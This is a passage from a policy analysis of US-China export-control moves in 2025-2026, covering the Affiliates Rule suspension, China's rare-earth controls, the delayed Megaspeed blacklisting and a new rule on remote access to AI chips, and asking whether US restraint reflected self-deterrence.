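The rule's docket number supports that report. BIS seems to begin these numbers with a date. The number on the notice that suspended the rule in November 2025 begins with 251106, and the number on the extension a year later begins with 261027. The Affiliates Rule's number begins with 250509. If that stands for May 9, 2025, BIS had a draft that day, three days before the Geneva statement, and issued the rule 143 days later. The number does not show who held the rule back, or why.

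Nor is it clear why officials released it when they did, just after American and Chinese negotiators had met in Madrid.

### China's controls of October 9

China's Commerce Ministry and customs administration published six announcements on October 9. According to the law firm Pillsbury, they covered rare earth production equipment, five more medium and heavy rare earths, rare earth technology, foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths, lithium battery materials, and synthetic diamonds and other very hard materials. Some provisions took effect immediately, and others were due to start on November 8.

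The announcement on foreign goods was new for China. A company outside the country would need a Chinese license to export a covered product if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the product's value, or if the producer had used certain Chinese rare earth technologies. The United States has long controlled foreign goods made with American parts or technology in much the same way. China also introduced its own 50 percent rule, under which officials would by default refuse licenses to foreign companies on its control lists and to the subsidiaries they half owned, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*.

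Greer probably exaggerated when he claimed that a South Korean company would need Beijing's permission to sell a smartphone in Australia. Capital Economics, a research firm cited by bne IntelliNews, checked the ministry's statements and concluded that the controls were narrower than it had first thought. The ministry said the foreign products covered were magnets, sputtering targets (materials used to coat chips) and similar items already on its control list. On that reading, a finished phone would need no license, though the magnets inside it might.

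On October 10 Trump threatened to impose an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and to control exports of all critical software. American shares lost about $2 trillion in value that day, the South China Morning Post reported. Two days later Beijing vowed to retaliate, according to Caixin's *Beijing Defends Rare Earth Curbs as U.S. Threatens New Tariffs* (2025).

The US was offering concessions within the week. On October 15, Bessent and Greer condemned China's plan as a "global supply chain power grab" (The Washington Times, 2025). But Bessent also suggested that day a longer pause in tariffs if China halted the plan, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Floats Longer-Term China Truce After Rare Earths Gambit* (2025). Negotiators worked out the terms in Kuala Lumpur later that month, and Trump and Xi agreed on the truce in Busan, South Korea, on October 30.

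### Retaliation, or a plan already made?

China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) called the rare earth controls "normal actions" to improve China's export control system. In the same statement, it described new port fees on American ships as countermeasures, a word it did not use for the rare earth controls. It also said that in the 20 days since the Madrid talks, Washington had blacklisted more Chinese companies, gone ahead with fees on Chinese ships, and issued an Affiliates Rule that affected "thousands of Chinese companies".

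A ministry spokesman said China issued the controls in response to both the risk of diversion and the American rule of September 29, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Pillsbury wrote only that China "may have" issued them in response. On October 16, according to Trivium China's *MofCom claps back at Bessent and Greer* (2025), the ministry said Dutch court records proved the rule had already harmed Chinese companies abroad. It was referring to a dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner.

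There is good evidence that China had prepared much of this beforehand. Six technical announcements are a lot to write in ten days. Geopolitechs' *Expert Suggests China Could Differentiate the U.S. From Other Countries* points out that the legal basis for controlling foreign goods was already a year old. The ministry was applying that provision, Article 49 of the October 2024 dual-use regulations, for the first time. The ministry also said that before the announcement it had assessed the effect on supply chains and notified other governments, including the American one. Greer, however, said that Washington had learned of the controls from public sources and that China had put off a phone call about them.

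China's 50 percent rule looks like an answer to the American one, which is only weak evidence that Chinese officials drafted it after September 29. They could have drafted it well before then, because the Treasury's version was old and lawyers had been expecting one from BIS for months.

Some analysts proposed motives other than retaliation for China's rare-earth controls. Chinese experts quoted in Asia News Network's *China’s move on rare earths aimed at safeguarding the industry* (2025) said the aim was to secure supply chains and ensure lawful trade. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *China’s New Rare-Earth Controls Send Shockwaves Through Global Supply Chains* suggested that the controls might give Xi extra leverage at his meeting with Trump. Bessent and Greer called the controls far out of proportion to any recent American measure, which would make sense if Beijing wanted more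 than the withdrawal of one rule.

Most likely, Chinese officials had the controls largely ready, and the American measures of September determined when they imposed them and perhaps how many they imposed at once. The Affiliates Rule was the broadest of those measures but not the only one, and the port fees due on October 14 might have provoked a response without it. If the rule caused the controls, issuing another like it would be dangerous, but if Beijing was going to act before the summit anyway, withholding the rule would have gained Washington very little.

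### What each side gave up

The two governments published no joint text. The table combines their separate accounts with details from Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* and Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes*. For shipping, it also draws on Ma (2026), *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*.

| Subject | United States | China |
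|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year | Suspended the October 9 controls for a year, and the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until November 27, 2026 |
| Tariffs | Halved a tariff linked to the drug fentanyl to 10 percent and dropped the threatened 100 percent | Ended retaliatory tariffs on many farm goods, but kept 10 percent on all American goods |
| Shipping | Suspended measures against China's maritime industry | Suspended its port fees on American ships |
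| Companies | | Took 15 American organizations off its export control list and suspended measures against 16 others. A US official said it would also end investigations of American chip companies |
| Purchases | | 12 million tons of soybeans that season and at least 25 million a year for three years, according to Washington |

The two accounts differ on rare earths. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) claims that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls, which would include those from April 2025. The Chinese ministry promised only to suspend the October controls, and Pillsbury found that its announcements did not mention the general licenses Washington said China would issue. China Briefing's *How Will China’s Rare Earth Export Controls Impact Industries and Businesses?* confirms that the April controls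 remained in force. China therefore kept the licensing system that had caused the magnet shortages that spring.

China also gave up little that had taken effect. It suspended its October controls on November 7, a day before many of them were due to start. The United States suspended a rule that had been in force for six weeks, though a temporary license had exempted some transactions. On export controls, both governments were roughly back where they had been in late September. That is a poor result for Washington if it wanted the rule for security reasons. It is not much better if officials meant the rule as leverage, because the main thing they got in return was the suspension of controls that China had announced after the rule came out.

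### The stay and its extension

In September the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) determined, in consultation with the Departments of Defense, Energy, State and the Treasury, that the old "legally distinct" standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" national security or foreign policy interests. Its suspension notice, *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), puts all of the rule's changes on hold from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026, but does not withdraw that finding. The only reason officials gave in the notice was that BIS would "continue to evaluate" American interests with regard to unlisted affiliates, and they did not mention China or the truce.

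Other documents make the reason clear. The Chinese ministry listed the two suspensions together in its October 31 statement, quoted by Pillsbury. The White House described the pause in rare earth controls as an exchange for rolling back the American rule, Hindustan Times reported. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Department of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes that Bessent announced the suspension before BIS did. According to Morrison Foerster, many people saw bargaining over the timetable of a published BIS rule as a break with past practice, particularly because the rule was not specific to China.

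The suspension covers affiliates of blacklisted companies everywhere, as the law firm Freshfields points out, so subsidiaries of blacklisted Russian and Iranian companies also benefited from a deal with Beijing. BIS could presumably have suspended the rule for Chinese companies alone, but that would have openly favored China.

Under the same notice, the restrictions would return on November 10, 2026, unless officials acted. On September 24, 2026, Bessent announced that the truce would run to January 10, 2027, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months*. BIS then extended the suspension to the same date in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published on November 9 and signed by Kessler. BIS again gave no substantive reason, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January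 10, 2027* (2026). Also on November 9, China extended the pause on its October 2025 controls to January 10, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*.

### How the episode could discourage later measures

Washington issued the rule, Beijing answered with a specific penalty, and Washington then suspended the rule. This was closer to ordinary coercion and was not self-deterrence in the sense used so far. The coercion worked even though most of the penalty never took effect.

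Any deterrent effect would come afterwards. Before October 2025, officials who proposed a broad measure against China had to guess whether Beijing would respond by restricting rare earths. Their opponents inside the government could now cite a case in which it did. Because the expiry dates are linked, China would probably let its October controls return if US officials let the Affiliates Rule return. Trivium China thought Beijing wanted Washington to pause all hostile measures during talks, not only tariff increases, so smaller steps might also look risky.

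The last blacklist additions before the 411-day gap came the day before China announced its controls, which fits this explanation. Staff losses at BIS do not explain why the additions stopped then.

Officials could also have drawn a more confident lesson. Beijing suspended its own controls too, after Trump had threatened a 100 percent tariff and the G7 governments had agreed to look for other suppliers. Beijing's reaction to a rule that reached thousands of companies may also be a poor guide to how it would react if BIS punished a single buyer. Its responses to narrower American measures that autumn included blacklisting several American drone companies, a much milder step than the rare earth controls.

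The truce did not end every provocation. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on November 25, 2026, Washington announced plans for new tariffs on major trading partners over excess manufacturing capacity, including a 20 percent rate for China. The Chinese ministry said it reserved the right to respond. The administration was evidently still willing to risk a quarrel over tariffs while it kept the Affiliates Rule suspended.

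## Megaspeed: a suspected diverter blacklisted only in November 2026

The H20 restriction and the Affiliates Rule each applied to a whole class of goods or companies. Megaspeed is a single Singapore company that US officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. They opened an investigation in 2024 but did not put the company on the Entity List until November 23, 2026. The case is the closest known example of how Washington treats a chip buyer it suspects of a violation when it has to decide on a penalty during trade talks. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department has not charged it, and no court has found that it broke any rule.

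### What officials suspected

Megaspeed began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. It now rents out the computing power of Nvidia chips and calls itself an official Nvidia cloud partner. Between 2023 and November 2025 the company and its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. That made it the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

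Much of the computing power went to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. In 2024 Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, also lent money to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which pledged its entire business as collateral. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of that year, according to a Reuters story carried by bdnews24 (2026).

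The violation officials had in mind could have been either moving the chips to China without a license or buying them on behalf of a Chinese company while they stayed in Malaysia. In November 2026 BIS stated that exporters had always needed a license if a company headquartered in China was the real purchaser, or if it remotely used more than half of a data center's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as writing that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to such companies. Many people in the industry had thought that renting computing power to Chinese customers was legal.

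On that reading, some of Megaspeed's purchases may have needed a license even if every chip is still where the company says it is. That would depend on how much of the capacity Alibaba used, which is not public. Megaspeed's lawyers could reply that BIS made this explicit only after the chips had arrived.

Megaspeed said in December 2025 that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected or reviewed the company and found no illicit transfers. None of the three has publicly confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*. Malaysia's trade minister did say in November 2026 that his ministry had received no evidence that Speedmatrix had broken Malaysian law. That month Megaspeed hired an American law firm to review its compliance and count its chips. If the count shows that chips Megaspeed bought are missing, that would be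 the clearest sign of physical diversion.

### From the first inquiry to the blacklist

The early dates come mostly from a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments issued on November 16, 2026. Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) sets them out:

- **2024.** Commerce opened its investigation after noticing signs of possible chip diversion.
- **May 2025.** Investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
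- **June 2025.** Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers also visited the company and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time.
- **Later, on a date the departments did not give.** Justice took the lead in a criminal investigation.

A "no sell" list binds only the company that keeps it, and Nvidia's may not have worked. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations says Megaspeed kept buying chips after June 2025. He also asked whether the ban covered Speedmatrix and another affiliate, PT Megaspeed International. Commerce has answered neither point, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), published by the conservative news site RedState. Bloomberg's $4.6 billion total covers imports up to November 2025, five months after the ban, but does not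 show when the last of them arrived.

Since February 2025, Singapore has been running its own investigation into possible false declarations about the purchase of servers. The authorities held Alice Huang's passport for eight months while they asked for American help in tracing shipments, and two people familiar with the case told reporters that Washington had cooperated little. Police and prosecutors eventually found too little evidence that she had committed an offense in connection with the declarations. They said they had received limited information from the United States and other countries. The police gave her a warning for playing down her role in the company and barred her from returning. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

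American investigators may not have helped Singapore because they wanted to protect their own case, or the office may have had too few people to handle the request. Fear of Beijing does not explain this very well, because Washington could have shared shipping records with Singapore privately.

Trump approved action against suspected diverters of Nvidia chips in May 2026, in August, and on November 5, according to an Axios report summarized in Hindustan Times' *Howard Lutnick stalled Trump's Nvidia chip crackdown on China despite repeated orders*. BIS listed Megaspeed 18 days after the third approval, about six months after the first, and 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company on its own account.

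### Bessent against Lutnick

White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Lutnick to act against Megaspeed since autumn 2025, according to IBTimes UK, which also draws on Axios. Colleagues repeatedly warned Kessler, the head of BIS, who reportedly told them, "That's a decision for the secretary." In May 2026, shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing, Lutnick received a memorandum that Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and National Security Adviser, had written on Megaspeed and Alice Huang. Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and others then urged Lutnick and Kessler to act, "and they were refusing", a source told Axios.

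The argument came to a head in the White House Situation Room on November 5, when Bessent asked Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. Hegseth, Rubio and Greer took Bessent's side. Lutnick seemed to agree but said he needed to check with the President, so the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. This account comes from Axios, which relied on six senior people who had attended the discussions or heard about them. Attack of the Fanboy's *What happened in the Situation Room meeting over Nvidia chip export controls?* relays it at length.

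Trump called Elon Musk, who also favored acting, and then said, "Let's get it done." Only Lutnick was opposed. On the way out he offered to "develop some options and come back", but the others told him the decision had been made.

Commerce denies part of this. "This is false," said spokesperson Kristen Eichamer. "Secretary Bessent and Secretary Lutnick had no such conversation." She did not immediately comment on the other allegations, including the three presidential approvals and what Lutnick said in the Oval Office.

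On November 13 Bessent made the main complaint under his own name. He told CNBC that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Trade Representative's office had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. "But Commerce has the pen," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Bessent blames US Commerce Dept over lack of export controls*. A cabinet member's public statement is stronger evidence than an anonymous account of a meeting, and it makes the disagreement between the departments hard to doubt. It does not show what Lutnick's reasons were, a question Bessent referred to Commerce.

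On paper, Commerce also has less power over the Entity List than Bessent made it sound. It chairs the interagency committee that adds companies to the list, but the committee decides by majority vote, according to the Federal Register (2024). The Treasury takes part only where appropriate. With the Treasury, the committee has five members, and State, Defense and the Treasury could have formed a majority without Commerce. Without the Treasury, State and Defense would have needed the Energy Department as well. The Trade Representative has no vote.

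Commerce does control publication, and it had reportedly left other entries unpublished after the committee approved them. No report says whether the committee ever voted on Megaspeed. If it voted to list the company, Commerce held up a decision the other agencies had already won. If it never voted, those agencies complained for months without forcing a vote they could probably have won, and may have been less determined than Bessent suggested.

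The accounts of these meetings probably came mostly from Lutnick's opponents, and they appeared when everyone involved had a reason to blame someone else. James Chen, a political scientist at Tamkang University in Taiwan, told CNA that the dispute looked more like "an internal power struggle" than a confrontation with China.

### Why the listing took so long

Lutnick told the group in the Oval Office that the measure "will start a trade war with China", according to Axios. People familiar with earlier discussions gave the same reason for his resistance in 2025. If they are right, the official in charge held back a penalty because of how he expected Beijing to respond. China is not known to have made a threat specifically about Megaspeed.

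The others disagreed with Lutnick about the danger and, according to a source, replied that China was already doing what he warned of. Bessent and Greer had both negotiated with Beijing, and Bessent was not opposed to concessions, since he had announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule himself. Two of the officials who knew most about China's position in the talks therefore thought Washington could blacklist Megaspeed without wrecking the truce.

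Trump's own view is less clear. One official told Axios that Lutnick had previously met the President in private to change his mind about the restrictions. Trump may have had second thoughts after approving them in May and August, or he may have assumed his staff would follow through and not checked. He approved them three times in six months, and if he never found out what became of them, he may not have wanted them very much.

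His remark of November 16, just before arriving, that he did not want to "insult China" explains the timing of the Megaspeed listing less well than the division of work between agencies does. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule, which BIS released on the day of the remark, while Commerce handled the listing, which came after the summit. The remark could explain why BIS waited to list Megaspeed, although the question had not been about the company. But the rule threatened far more Chinese business than blacklisting one Singapore company did, so an administration trying to avoid offense before the summit would have published the listing first and the rule afterward.

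Critics blame the delay on the Commerce Department's closeness to Nvidia. In August 2025 the company's top lawyer, Tim Teter, contacted Commerce investigators who had already declined to meet. According to RedState, he said Kessler had led him to believe that Nvidia could speak with them. The New York Times reported that the case moved to the Justice Department after Teter contacted Commerce officials, and that Justice later asked Commerce to pause its work. Commerce says its agents followed procedure. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the department's handling of the case.

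Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went further and accused Lutnick of putting personal profit above the public interest. The New York Times also reported that Lutnick allegedly tried to weaken the chip restrictions. Its example was a Malaysian data center due to open in 2027 and expected to serve a Chinese technology company. The center's future operator is a client of Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial company Lutnick once led and his sons now run, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. This raises a conflict-of-interest question, but it is not evidence that money delayed the Megaspeed listing.

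It is also unclear what Nvidia would have gained from the delay. If its "no sell" list worked, the company had already given up Megaspeed's business. Nvidia might still have preferred that the government not publicly label one of its largest Asian customers a diversion risk, since that would have invited the questions Bessent asked on television about how well Nvidia had checked the customer.

A more innocent explanation is that prosecutors did not want a regulator to take public action while they were gathering evidence. The reported request to pause suggests that something like this happened. But a listing would not have tipped Megaspeed off, because it had known it was under suspicion since June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief executive. BIS also eventually listed the company while the criminal investigation was still open. And when the two departments defended their record in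 the joint statement, they did not say that prosecutors had asked Commerce to delay a listing, though that would have been a good answer to the critics.

Commerce may have thought the evidence was too thin. Singapore's prosecutors reached that view of the evidence against Alice Huang, and Megaspeed says three sets of inspectors found nothing. However, to blacklist a company, BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that its activities run against US interests. Four agencies apparently thought the evidence met that standard, and nobody has described any evidence about the chips that came to light between November 5 and November 23.

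Political pressure to act did grow in those weeks. Newspapers reported a close personal relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and said US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had reached no conclusion about it, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Members of both parties demanded to know why Megaspeed could still buy American technology. On November 12 the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee asked Lutnick to testify, and Reuters reported that senior White House officials were discussing whether to push Lutnick out.

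The scandal therefore probably determined when BIS acted. Without it, the third approval might have gone the way of the first two.

### What the blacklisting stops

BIS listed seven companies: Megaspeed, its parent Swiftdata, four affiliates in Southeast Asia, and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. BIS cited the risk that they would pass advanced chips to unauthorized users. Exporters now need a license to sell them anything under US export control, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", said Apex had never diverted restricted chips, and promised to contest the decision.

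McGuire read the text within minutes of its release and wrote that it had "ZERO effect" (quoted in HeadTopics' German report *US-Sanktionen*, 2026). His objection concerns goods made outside the United States. American export rules normally cover goods that are in the country, come from it or contain enough American parts, but TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. The United States controls foreign-made goods through foreign direct product rules, which cover items that foreign factories make with American technology.

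One of these rules applies only to companies whose Entity List entry is marked "footnote 4". BIS gave 13 companies that mark in October 2023, when it blacklisted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries. Foundries, the factories that make chips for other companies, then needed a license to supply them, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *more products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains. The Megaspeed entries do not have the mark, and McGuire concluded that Megaspeed could keep buying Nvidia chips from Taiwan.

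McGuire seems to have overstated the problem. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points to a separate direct product rule that covers advanced computing chips worldwide, whoever the buyer is. BIS deliberately kept that rule when it revised the regulations in November. The Entity List restriction applies to everything under US export control, which therefore includes advanced Nvidia chips even when they come straight from Taiwan. Without footnote 4, Megaspeed may still be able to get less powerful foreign-made AI chips, networking chips and other equipment. That gap matters because a data center needs a good deal of such equipment, but it is much smaller than the one McGuire described.

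McGuire also noted that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, whether or not the buyer is listed. The listing still matters because BIS reviews ordinary applications for those countries case by case but presumes it will deny applications to supply Megaspeed.

He suggested that BIS had either made a mistake or narrowed the penalty on purpose. BIS does not appear to have given a public explanation.

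The suspension of the Affiliates Rule leaves another gap, unrelated to footnote 4. While it lasts, Megaspeed could set up a new subsidiary in Malaysia, and BIS would have to find that subsidiary and list it separately.

A listing also doesn't stop a company from using chips it already has, so Megaspeed can keep running its hardware, although it may struggle to get spare parts. A step by Malaysia may hurt Megaspeed more. The day after the listing, Malaysia's trade ministry said it would advise every data center operator in the country not to provide space, infrastructure or services to the seven companies.

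### The data center rule of November 16

A week before it listed Megaspeed, BIS restricted the whole business of renting AI chips to Chinese customers from abroad. It released the rule on November 16, two days before Trump landed in Shenzhen, and the rule took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it. The rule has two main parts.

The first requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on what it shipped and to whom. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how well the country enforces export controls and how much it cooperates with American investigators, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*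 (2026). Under a separate arrangement for the United Arab Emirates, exporters need a license unless everyone involved has prior approval, but BIS presumes it will grant one.

The second part applies to data centers anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a license if it knows that a data center will give companies headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP, or roughly 750 H100s. Megaspeed's business was far larger. Even at $100,000 per chip, a deliberately high figure that includes the chip's share of the server, $4.6 billion would have bought 46,000 chips.

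BIS tried to block the obvious ways around the limit:

- **Splitting up.** An operator cannot divide the chips among several small sites if the sites share work, because BIS counts linked data centers as one.
- **Intermediaries.** The limit also covers a customer outside China that trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies them to one.
- **Changing customers later.** An operator that starts renting to Chinese companies after the chips arrive needs permission then. The supplier must warn the buyer of this in advance.
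- **Not asking.** Suppliers have to obtain information about how the data center checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data center will not provide it, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, is exempt if the supplier files a report. This exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. The exemption for American companies is in the first part of the rule, so an American cloud provider that rents enough chips to a Chinese customer still seems to need a license under the second part.

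Operators who were already renting a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a license or face future export restrictions, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). BIS did not define "significant volume." In the rule, Commerce also raised the possibility of restricting imports from countries that tolerate evasion, The Vanguard USA reports.

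The rule depends heavily on Commerce's willingness to enforce it and to refuse licenses. BIS will review applications for restricted data centers case by case, without a presumption of denial. Peter Harrell, the former National Security Council official, warned Schneider in *Jensen Returns*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, that Trump might direct BIS to issue so many licenses that the rule would be full of exceptions. In the same conversation, McGuire called the tightening "very positive" but doubted that Commerce would enforce it, given its record.

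### Beijing's response so far

China's Commerce Ministry said on November 17 that it was strongly dissatisfied with the rule and would take countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the American steps an abuse of export controls, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore’s Megaspeed*. Two days later the rule took effect and Trump met Xi. Chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account of the meeting. Xi spoke of managing differences constructively and preventing escalation.

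China then passed up an easy way to retaliate. Its suspension of the ban on mineral exports to the United States was due to expire on November 27, and China could have let it lapse without a new announcement. On November 24, the day after the Megaspeed listing, the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, The Business Times reports. Soon afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets. No Chinese penalty for the listing had become public by the end of November.

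On this evidence, Lutnick was wrong to expect a trade war, but he had reportedly given his warnings in different circumstances. By late November, Trump had just met Xi and had pressed Nvidia to take back Jensen Huang, a prominent supporter of chip sales to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Beijing found Trump's support for Huang "very reassuring", although it had probably planned the minerals extension earlier. Xi also has reason to want calm while he prepares for a leadership congress in 2027, according to *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Beijing might have reacted more strongly to a listing in the autumn of 2025, when the two governments were imposing new controls on each other.

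Beijing may also be waiting to see how strictly the US enforces the rule. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese Commerce Ministry, said that China was "having some patience" and that its response would depend on the damage to Chinese companies. The damage could be large. The Institute for Progress had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centers abroad, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. Nvidia had just stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, so Chinese companies had fewer ways to replace any computing power they might lose.

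Most of the damage has not happened yet, because the rule gives existing arrangements time to adjust. The table lists both the American and Chinese deadlines. The deadlines for shipments and existing rentals are calculated from the rule's effective date.

| Date | Deadline |
|---|---|
| December 19, 2026 | Last day to complete shipments that were on their way when the rule appeared |
| January 10, 2027 | End of the trade truce, of the Affiliates Rule's suspension and of China's pause on its October 2025 controls |
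| January 19, 2027 | End of public comments on the data center rule |
| January 27, 2027 | End of China's pause on the minerals ban |
| February 17, 2027 | Data centers already renting to Chinese companies must have a license |

China therefore has to decide about the minerals three weeks before the rule fully applies to the data centers its companies already use. It could extend the pause again for a short time and keep the threat in reserve. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai similarly said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip measure went further.

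## Do the five cases show self-deterrence?

Self-deterrence best explains two of the five cases: the blacklist entries that an interagency committee approved but Commerce never published and, less certainly, the long delay over Megaspeed. China used ordinary coercion to make Washington back down on the Affiliates Rule. Nvidia's lobbying explains the H200 decision better than fear does, and the evidence on the H20 is mixed.

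| Case | What officials eased or held back | Chinese pressure beforehand | Reason officials gave | Who pressed for easing | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20, July 2025 | An existing control, three months old | Magnet shortages that spring, already easing in June | Part of the deal on magnets; Huawei had an equivalent chip | Nvidia | Beijing discouraged purchases and Nvidia sold few |
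| Revenue share and H200, August to December 2025 | An existing control | No public threat tied to the H200 | Sales would reduce demand for Chinese chips | Nvidia | Beijing capped purchases; Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026 |
| Unpublished measures, from May 2025 | New rules and penalties | Objections to new controls in general, then the rare earth controls of October 2025 | None | Kessler, according to anonymous sources | The truce held; DeepSeek and CXMT stayed off the Entity List |
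| Affiliates Rule, November 2025 | A rule in force for six weeks | Sweeping rare earth controls, announced ten days after the rule | An exchange for China's suspension of those controls | Beijing | Both sides extended their suspensions to January 10, 2027 |
| Megaspeed, until November 2026 | A penalty on one company | None tied to the company | None | Lutnick, according to anonymous sources | BIS listed the company; no public retaliation by the end of November |

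### Which explanation fits which case

The Affiliates Rule is the easiest case to judge, and it was fairly clearly coercion rather than self-deterrence. Beijing announced its rare earth restrictions before Washington gave way, so American officials did not have to imagine a penalty. The restrictions "forced Washington to delay" the rule, as The Wire China (2025) put it. Officials might instead have issued the rule to trade it away, but they got little for it beyond relief from controls that China announced after the rule was issued, and someone who creates a bargaining chip usually hopes for more.

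Fear of Beijing is least convincing as an explanation in the H200 case. China was hardly asking for the chip, so allowing sales would have been a strange way to placate it. In 2026 Beijing resisted efforts by both Trump and Huang to get the H200 back into the Chinese market, The Korea Times reports. Greer said that May that Beijing would decide whether Chinese companies bought such chips, and that officials there often saw American high technology as a threat to China's development, according to ABC Color's *Greer dice que los semiconductores no se trataron durante la cumbre* (2026). The remaining explanations are Huang's lobbying, a sincere belief that sales would hold back Chinese chipmakers, and money. The sums were too small to be the main reason. Lobbying and belief are hard to separate, since Nvidia supplied much of the argument, but together they explain the decision well.

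The H20 case is harder to classify. In May 2025 the administration did not act as if it feared retaliation. CSIS's *London Calling* recounts that when China kept rare earths scarce after the Geneva talks, Washington responded with new controls and Rubio announced steps to revoke Chinese students' visas. Beijing never formally left the Geneva agreement. It delayed export licenses until the Americans returned to negotiations, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. Both sides were retaliating, and in such a dispute a trade of chips for rare earth magnets is plausible.

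But magnet shipments had recovered before the administration released the H20. The administration may have been keeping its side of a bargain after China had kept its own, trying to prevent another cutoff, or giving Huang what he wanted. Only trying to prevent another cutoff would count as self-deterrence, and the evidence for that motive comes mainly from one newspaper's anonymous sources. Self-deterrence also requires officials to still think they have good reason to act, but by July senior officials were dismissing the H20 as outdated. If they meant it, they gave up nothing they valued by releasing the chip. The order of events makes revenue an unlikely motive. In *U.S.-China chip war* (Gordon, 2025), Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, said he saw the 15 percent as an add-on to a decision the administration had already signaled. A bargain that Nvidia helped along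 is the most likely explanation, by a small margin.

The approved blacklist entries come closest to the definition. Commerce could have published them at any time, and the committee's vote meant officials had found reason to act. A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and had tried to get advanced American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Several people said Kessler still avoided listing Chinese parties because he feared escalation. No report mentions a specific penalty that Beijing had threatened for listing DeepSeek or CXMT. When news of draft listings leaked in May 2025, the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the United States of abusing export controls but named no countermeasure, according to the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP's *Chính quyền Mỹ lên kế hoạch đưa nhiều hãng sản xuất chip*.

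The one serious alternative explanation is that Trump and Xi may have had an understanding in October 2025 that neither side would add controls, and the US Commerce Department was keeping to it. China's Commerce Ministry implied there was one when it said the data center rule of November 2026 departed from an "important consensus" between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought Beijing had probably sought assurances about new controls at the September summit. The suspensions the two governments announced in 2025 do not include a general promise of this kind, but Washington might not want to publish one. If American officials made such a promise because they feared another rare earth cutoff, fear would still be the reason for their restraint.

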